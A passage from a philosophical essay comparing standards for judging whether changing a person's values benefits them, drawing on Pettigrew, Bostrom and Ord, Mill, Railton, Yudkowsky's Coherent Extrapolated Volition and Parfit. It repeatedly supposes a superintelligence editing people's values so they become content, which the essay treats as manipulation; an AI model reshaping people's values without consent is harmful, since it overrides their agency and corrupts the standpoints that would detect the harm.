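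## Which standpoint could judge such a change

Even if we found someone the superintelligence had never influenced, she would still need a standpoint from which to judge whether the edited people were better off. She could go by what they wanted before the edit, what they want now, or a mixture of the two. She could look for people who have lived both ways, or try to work out what the edited people would want if they knew more. Or she could set everyone's wishes aside and ask whether their lives contain the things that make a life good.

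We can test each of these on the earlier cases. A good judge should object when a news feed turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but not when a reluctant child learns to read.

### The earlier self

The earlier self's great advantage as a judge is that the change can't have influenced her. A rule that interveners always need her agreement would have forbidden biting the vampires' neighbour, brainwashing Beth and converting Bob.

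A veto for the present self needn't keep people as they are, because some people want to want different things. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. He would still like to value frivolity a little more, and he feels sure he will if he spends time with his friend Gail, so his present self would not veto that change.

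The earlier self can be a poor judge of a change. The child would veto her reading lessons, and a patient in a psychotic episode may veto the treatment that keeps her alive. The contented liftman has no earlier self to ask. People may also object to a change just because it is a change.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% kept their own service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Most people in each group preferred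 what they already had, just as humans prefer being human and vampires prefer being vampires.

Their reversal test is a way to detect this bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she needs to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Usually only a few points on a scale are better than the points on either side of them, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one. The child who vetoes her lessons probably wouldn't want to forget the words she can already read, and she can't easily explain why that number of words is exactly right.

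The reversal test only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord apply it mainly to intelligence, and they consider several defenses of the current level. Evolution may have produced the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart. The disadvantages of changing may outweigh the gains, as they might if everyone became four inches taller. The risks may be too great, or the change may turn someone into a different person. They think none of these defenses succeeds for intelligence.

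The challenge is easier to meet when the change is to a person's values. A man might refuse both a pill that would make him slightly more ambitious and one that would make him slightly less so. He can say that he is judging both pills by his present values, and that by those values he would act worse with any others. His present values rank best because he is using them as the measure. Bostrom and Ord also accept that their test is less definite for very large changes, since a wider range of possibilities is more likely to contain a best point.

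The problem with this defence is that if the man would refuse any change to his values, good or bad, his refusal is not evidence that a particular change is bad. It is as uninformative as the vampires' enthusiasm. It may still be wrong to change him without his permission.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test can sometimes separate the two kinds of objection. They imagine a poison in the water that slightly dulls everyone's mind, and a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the poison. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

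We can try the same test on values. Suppose a virus makes people less compassionate and a treatment exactly offsets it. When the virus dies out, the treatment will leave everyone more compassionate than before. Someone who objected to a compassion pill should now want a dose of the virus. If he doesn't, he was probably objecting to change itself.

### The later self

Governments sometimes influence choices by changing how they present the options, without removing any. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a nudge. For example, a cafeteria menu might list the healthy dishes first, because people tend to pick what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

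Pettigrew (2022) explains the standard in *Nudging for changing selves*. A nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it when asked after it has worked, supposing she had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought. This works well for the menu, since most people wanted to be healthy before they reached the counter.

L. A. Paul and Sunstein have since argued, in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), that the standard gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a critic of Sunstein on the case of Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation and will think he chose well whichever way his doctor nudges him. The doctor could therefore justify either nudge by Thomas's later opinion, just as Harman's fourteen-year-old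 could justify either choice by her future gladness.

Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare might decide such cases, though they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. If welfare decides them, the later self's approval no longer settles whether the change was good.

Sometimes the later self will regret the choice either way. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book poor and regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her current standards, know that the book would have met them, and regret not writing it.

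The later self's answer also depends on what we ask. Pettigrew notes that someone may be glad she made a choice but not glad that somebody nudged her into it, because she wants to be the author of her own life. Many former psychiatric patients gave this kind of mixed answer. But a more thorough modification could also remove the wish to be the author of one's life.

Pettigrew's main example is a man who prefers not to have children but knows that he would love an adopted child. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad about both the child and the nudge. The nudge passes the test of later approval, yet it seems wrong. The obvious remedy is to ask him before and after, and allow the nudge only if he agrees both times.

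Pettigrew shows that this isn't enough either. In the table, another man scores the two lives on a notional scale where higher is better.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| His scores now, and later if he stays childless | 120 | 128 |
| His scores if he becomes a parent | 8 | 12 |

He prefers parenthood beforehand and would still prefer it afterwards. But parenthood would lower his opinion of both lives so much that he would score his own at 12, when he could have had a life he scored at 120. Carroll and colleagues' rule that every version of a person must agree would also allow this change, because each version compares the two lives correctly by its own scores and none considers how far parenthood lowers those scores.

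### Giving each self some weight

One reason to listen to both selves is that an old wish doesn't obviously stop mattering when a person no longer has it. Derek Parfit discusses this in *Reasons and Persons*. Some desires, such as wanting an ice cream this afternoon, matter only if you still have them when the time comes. But a young man who longs to be a poet may want this whether or not he goes on wanting it. If he loses interest at forty, most people would say his long-held wish doesn't mean he should write poems anyway.

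Another of Parfit's examples seems to support the earlier self's standpoint. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and she may reasonably feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man he was.

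The young man thinks that growing richer and more conservative would corrupt him. The older man could say that he has simply learned more about the world. If we side with the young man only because we admire socialists, our reason isn't that he is the earlier self.

Pettigrew gives a reason for respecting past wishes that doesn't depend on sharing them. Roshni has benefited from sacrifices made by her grandmother, who valued education highly. Roshni cares less about education, but it seems reasonable for her to take her grandmother's wishes into account. Pettigrew thinks people can owe their past selves the same consideration, and owe more when the sacrifice was larger. On this view, Beth owes something to her past self because she still uses what she learned in her years of study before the brainwashing. She might keep up a few of the interests she loved then.

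He combines the selves by treating a person as a group with one member for each time in her life. Each member scores every possible life, and the present self chooses on behalf of the group by taking a weighted average:

$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here *o* is a possible life, *Uᵢ(o)* is the score that self *i* gives it, and *αᵢ* is the weight of that self. When the outcome is uncertain, the present self uses her own probability estimates.

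With the invented numbers for Paul's vampires, the woman's values don't change if she stays human, and she scores that life at 7 throughout. If she becomes a vampire, her human self scores the new life at 2 and her vampire self scores it at 9.

| Weight given to the vampire self | Score for staying human | Score for becoming a vampire | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 3.75 | Stay human |
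| 50% | 7 | 5.5 | Stay human |
| 80% | 7 | 7.6 | Become a vampire |

The answer reverses when the vampire self's weight passes five sevenths (about 71%). In Pettigrew's first adoption example, the man scores a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would score parenthood at 128. Adoption therefore wins once his future self's weight passes one thirtieth. Pettigrew uses weights of three quarters and one quarter, and concludes that the government may nudge the man to adopt.

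The result therefore depends on how we choose the weights. If we give every year of life equal weight, which sounds fair, the vampire years of a woman bitten at thirty would pass the 71% mark after 75 years, and their share would keep growing because vampires are immortal. Pettigrew himself warns that averaging becomes less plausible when the possible lives contain different numbers of selves.

Pettigrew thinks people should normally give every self some weight, but may give less to a self whose values seem alien to them. With large modifications, this can leave the two selves in disagreement. The woman may give the vampire little weight because she hardly recognises herself in it, and after the bite the vampire may give the woman little weight for the same reason. Pettigrew replies that someone choosing for a group must consider what the others want, but not how much weight they would have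 given each person. That is a fair answer for a person making a choice, but it doesn't help an outsider who has to decide between the two selves.

He also says that people needn't give any weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. That seems right for a reformed racist looking back on his youth. But Bob the believer may come to think that his old self was helping the conspirators, and he would then have a reason, produced by the conversion itself, to ignore the only self that would object to it.

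In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri (2022) points out that in Pettigrew's theory, rationality requires only that the weights a person gives to their different selves add up to one. She discusses Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He now wants to sign, but knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because he is closer to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits. Burri thinks it would be reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. The theory allows this, but the moral judgement has to come from outside it.

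Pettigrew thinks that when someone hasn't decided on any weights, a government shouldn't supply weights the person wouldn't have chosen. He argues that a government shouldn't have the power to shape its citizens' aims, just as it shouldn't put party propaganda in schools. He doesn't appeal to autonomy, because the nudged parent endorses his new values on reflection, and many liberals count that as autonomy.

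### People who know both lives

In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill says that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is better. If nearly all of them prefer one, he counts it as the better pleasure, and if they disagree, the majority decides. He thinks it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if fools disagree, it is because they "only know their own side of the question".

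This rule works well for the reading lessons, since literate adults remember being unable to read. It also works for the Parkinson's patient, whose doctors could undo the effect of the current and ask him again. It helps less with religious groups, because former members disagree and the majority view depends on which of them researchers find.

Paul's vampires all used to be human, so they seem to meet Mill's requirement that judges have experienced both lives. But Mill thought experience of both wasn't enough. Some people who once loved poetry come to prefer idle amusements, and he says this is because they have lost the ability to enjoy anything better. He compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily if nobody feeds it. So he relies on the judgment of people who are still equally able to enjoy both.

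Hardly any vampire could pass that test, because she may remember a summer afternoon fondly but can't enjoy one now. The test also seems too strict. An adult can't enjoy her old picture books as she did at four, and nobody thinks this makes her unfit to judge whether learning to read was good for her.

The rule fails when the change destroys the ability to compare. A lobotomy patient may be unable to weigh his new life against his old one, so Mill would be right not to count his opinion. But only people who have had a severe lobotomy know from experience what life is like after one, so nobody is left to judge. The same is true of the liftman, because no one in London has been both an Epsilon and an Alpha.

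### A better-informed self

We could imagine a well-informed person instead of looking for one. In papers from 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly would want him to drink clear fluids.

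For Railton, a person's good is what this adviser would want the actual person to want, not what the adviser would want for himself. An all-knowing Lonnie would have no use for a phrase book, but he could want the real Lonnie to buy one. Railton's account gives sensible results for Bob, whose adviser would know that the conspiracy theories were false, and for the prisoner in Peking, whose adviser would know that he had never been a spy.

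David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how a fully informed adviser could learn what every possible life is like. Reports wouldn't be enough, because some things can only be learned by experience. But living all the lives one after another wouldn't work either. Part of what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never considered any other life is not knowing the alternatives, and an adviser who remembered a hundred other lives would miss that.

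Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia before each life and restoring all the memories at the end. He doubts that anyone could combine so many outlooks into one sound judgement, and the adviser might even go mad. An adviser who managed it might see our lives as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that what someone can appreciate depends on her character. To understand a daredevil's life from the inside, a timid woman would need to become bolder, and to understand a nun's life she would need some faith. A version of her who had acquired everything needed to advise her would be a very different person, and the timid woman might see no reason to accept that person's advice.

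This brings back the vampire problem. If the adviser needs to know what being a vampire is like, someone has to bite her first. She will then probably advise the human to accept the bite, and we can't tell whether that is because of what she learned or because the bite changed her.

### Extrapolating everyone

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies the idea to all of humanity. He proposes that the first superintelligence should start by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree.

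Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, so in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition.

Judging gets harder as the person we imagine becomes less like Fred. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the present Fred. The diamond is a short distance away, because Fred would agree at once. At a medium distance, the explanation would take long education and argument. At a long distance, Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also uses "spread" for how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself.

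In another example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky imagines reducing Fred's hatred and concludes that Fred would then be horrified by his earlier plan, so he doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Reducing someone's hatred is a modification, even if it takes place only in a prediction. Yudkowsky can defend it because Fred rejects killing from hatred, so the change follows a standard Fred already holds. Yudkowsky wants this to apply to every such change, so that a person's volition takes into account only the desires she would want it to. That would include Giang's wish to be less serious but exclude a wish that a programmer thought Giang ought to have.

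The best available way to stop the idealisation from becoming a modification itself is to rely on standards the person already has. This is only a partial answer, because a modification may have supplied those standards. If officials extrapolated Henry in *Brave New World*, they would begin with his conditioned ideas of what a better person is like. If a superintelligence edited people first and extrapolated them afterwards, it might find that they wished to be even more like what it had made them. We could require the starting point to have a certain kind of history, but someone would have to decide which histories qualify.

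The liftman is the hardest case. To find out what he would want if he thought faster, we would have to imagine giving back the intelligence that the factory took away. The resulting person might bitterly resent the factory, but officials could say that he was a different man, and Rosati's argument would partly support them.

One of Yudkowsky's two safeguards against trusting a self that has changed too much is to make it easier for distant selves to prevent things than to demand them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes. Under this rule, an imagined vampire could not order anyone to accept the bite.

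The other safeguard applies to human helpers. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate your wishes further than you would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives for those others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that, with exceptions such as parents and young children. By this rule, the parents in *Katz* went too far. They probably thought their adult children would leave the church if they saw it clearly, but the children had heard this and disagreed.

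One advantage of a prediction over an actual modification is that the person stays the same. She can look at what her imagined self recommends, ask why, and refuse. She loses this protection if a superintelligence acts on the prediction without asking her.

Yudkowsky also accepts that programmers have to choose the first method of extrapolation. He hopes a decent first method would let humanity choose a better one, and says different starting methods might or might not lead to the same result. If they don't, the programmers' choice would partly decide what humanity "really" wanted. He describes the proposal as unfinished and says he might scrap it.

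### A list of good things

All these standpoints depend on what somebody wants or would want. Objective list theories, as Parfit named them, hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated.

Judged by a list of what is good and bad for people, a change can be bad even if no one affected complains. The liftman in *Brave New World* has little knowledge and hardly any developed abilities, so his rapture on the roof doesn't settle whether his conditioning was good for him. Edited humans who loved their lives would still have suffered manipulation. Reading lessons can be good for a child by the same standard, even while the child is still crying about them.

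But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and philosophers have produced different lists. The legal philosopher John Finnis includes religion and thinks that the basic goods are self-evident. Martha Nussbaum hopes that people from different cultures can agree on her list of capabilities through discussion. A Delta from *Brave New World* who read Finnis would probably not find knowledge self-evidently good, because nurses gave him electric shocks when he reached for books. We trust our own sense of what is obvious more than his, but our upbringing produced ours too.

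Some things may still be objectively good. If knowledge is good for people, it was good for the Deltas too, whatever they thought. But it is hard to find out what is good, and the people trying to do so have been modified themselves. Discussion among people with very different histories is a reasonable protection, because no single upbringing has shaped them all, but it would no longer protect them if a superintelligence had influenced everyone taking part.

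Even an agreed list of goods may not establish how much each one matters. The Parkinson's patient had to choose between sound judgement and the ability to move, and both would be on most lists. Nor does a list help weigh a vampire's gains against her losses. In disputes about deafness, people disagree about whether hearing belongs on the list.

Parfit suggests that the best things for a person might be worthwhile activities that she also wants and enjoys. On this view, neither contentment with a trivial life nor joyless achievement is worth much, so later approval would matter but would not be enough. But an intervener could supply both the activity and the passion for it, as the dean did with Beth, and he could claim that her life now goes well by this standard. Critics who object to the manipulation would need some way to weigh it against her books.

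### The judges and the cases

Assuming the change has already happened, the entries below give each judge's opinion on whether it was good for the person changed. The idealised self starts from the person as she was before the change. "None" means that the judge doesn't exist, can't compare the two lives, or needs someone else to supply the answer. "Few accept" means that hardly anyone would follow the judge's opinion. The weighted selves give a result only if every self agrees or someone has set the weights.

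| Change | Earlier self | Later self | Weighted selves | People who know both lives | Idealised self | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reluctant child learns to read | Bad (few accept) | Good | None | Good | Good | Good |
| A vampire bites the unwilling neighbour | Bad | Good | None | None | None | None |
| Doctors treat a psychotic patient who refuses, and who later sees the need | Bad (few accept) | Good | None | Good | Good | Good |
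| Recruiters deceive someone, who becomes a sincere convert | Bad | Good | None | None | None | None |
| A Parkinson's patient gives up clear judgement to be able to move | Good | None | None | Good | Good | None |
| A crash paralyses a woman, who comes to value her life | Bad | None | None | None | None | Bad |
| Officials design a contented liftman | None | Good (few accept) | Good (few accept) | None | None | Bad |
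| A news feed turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Bad | Good (few accept) | None | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| A superintelligence edits everyone to be content | Bad | Good (few accept) | None | None | Bad | Bad |
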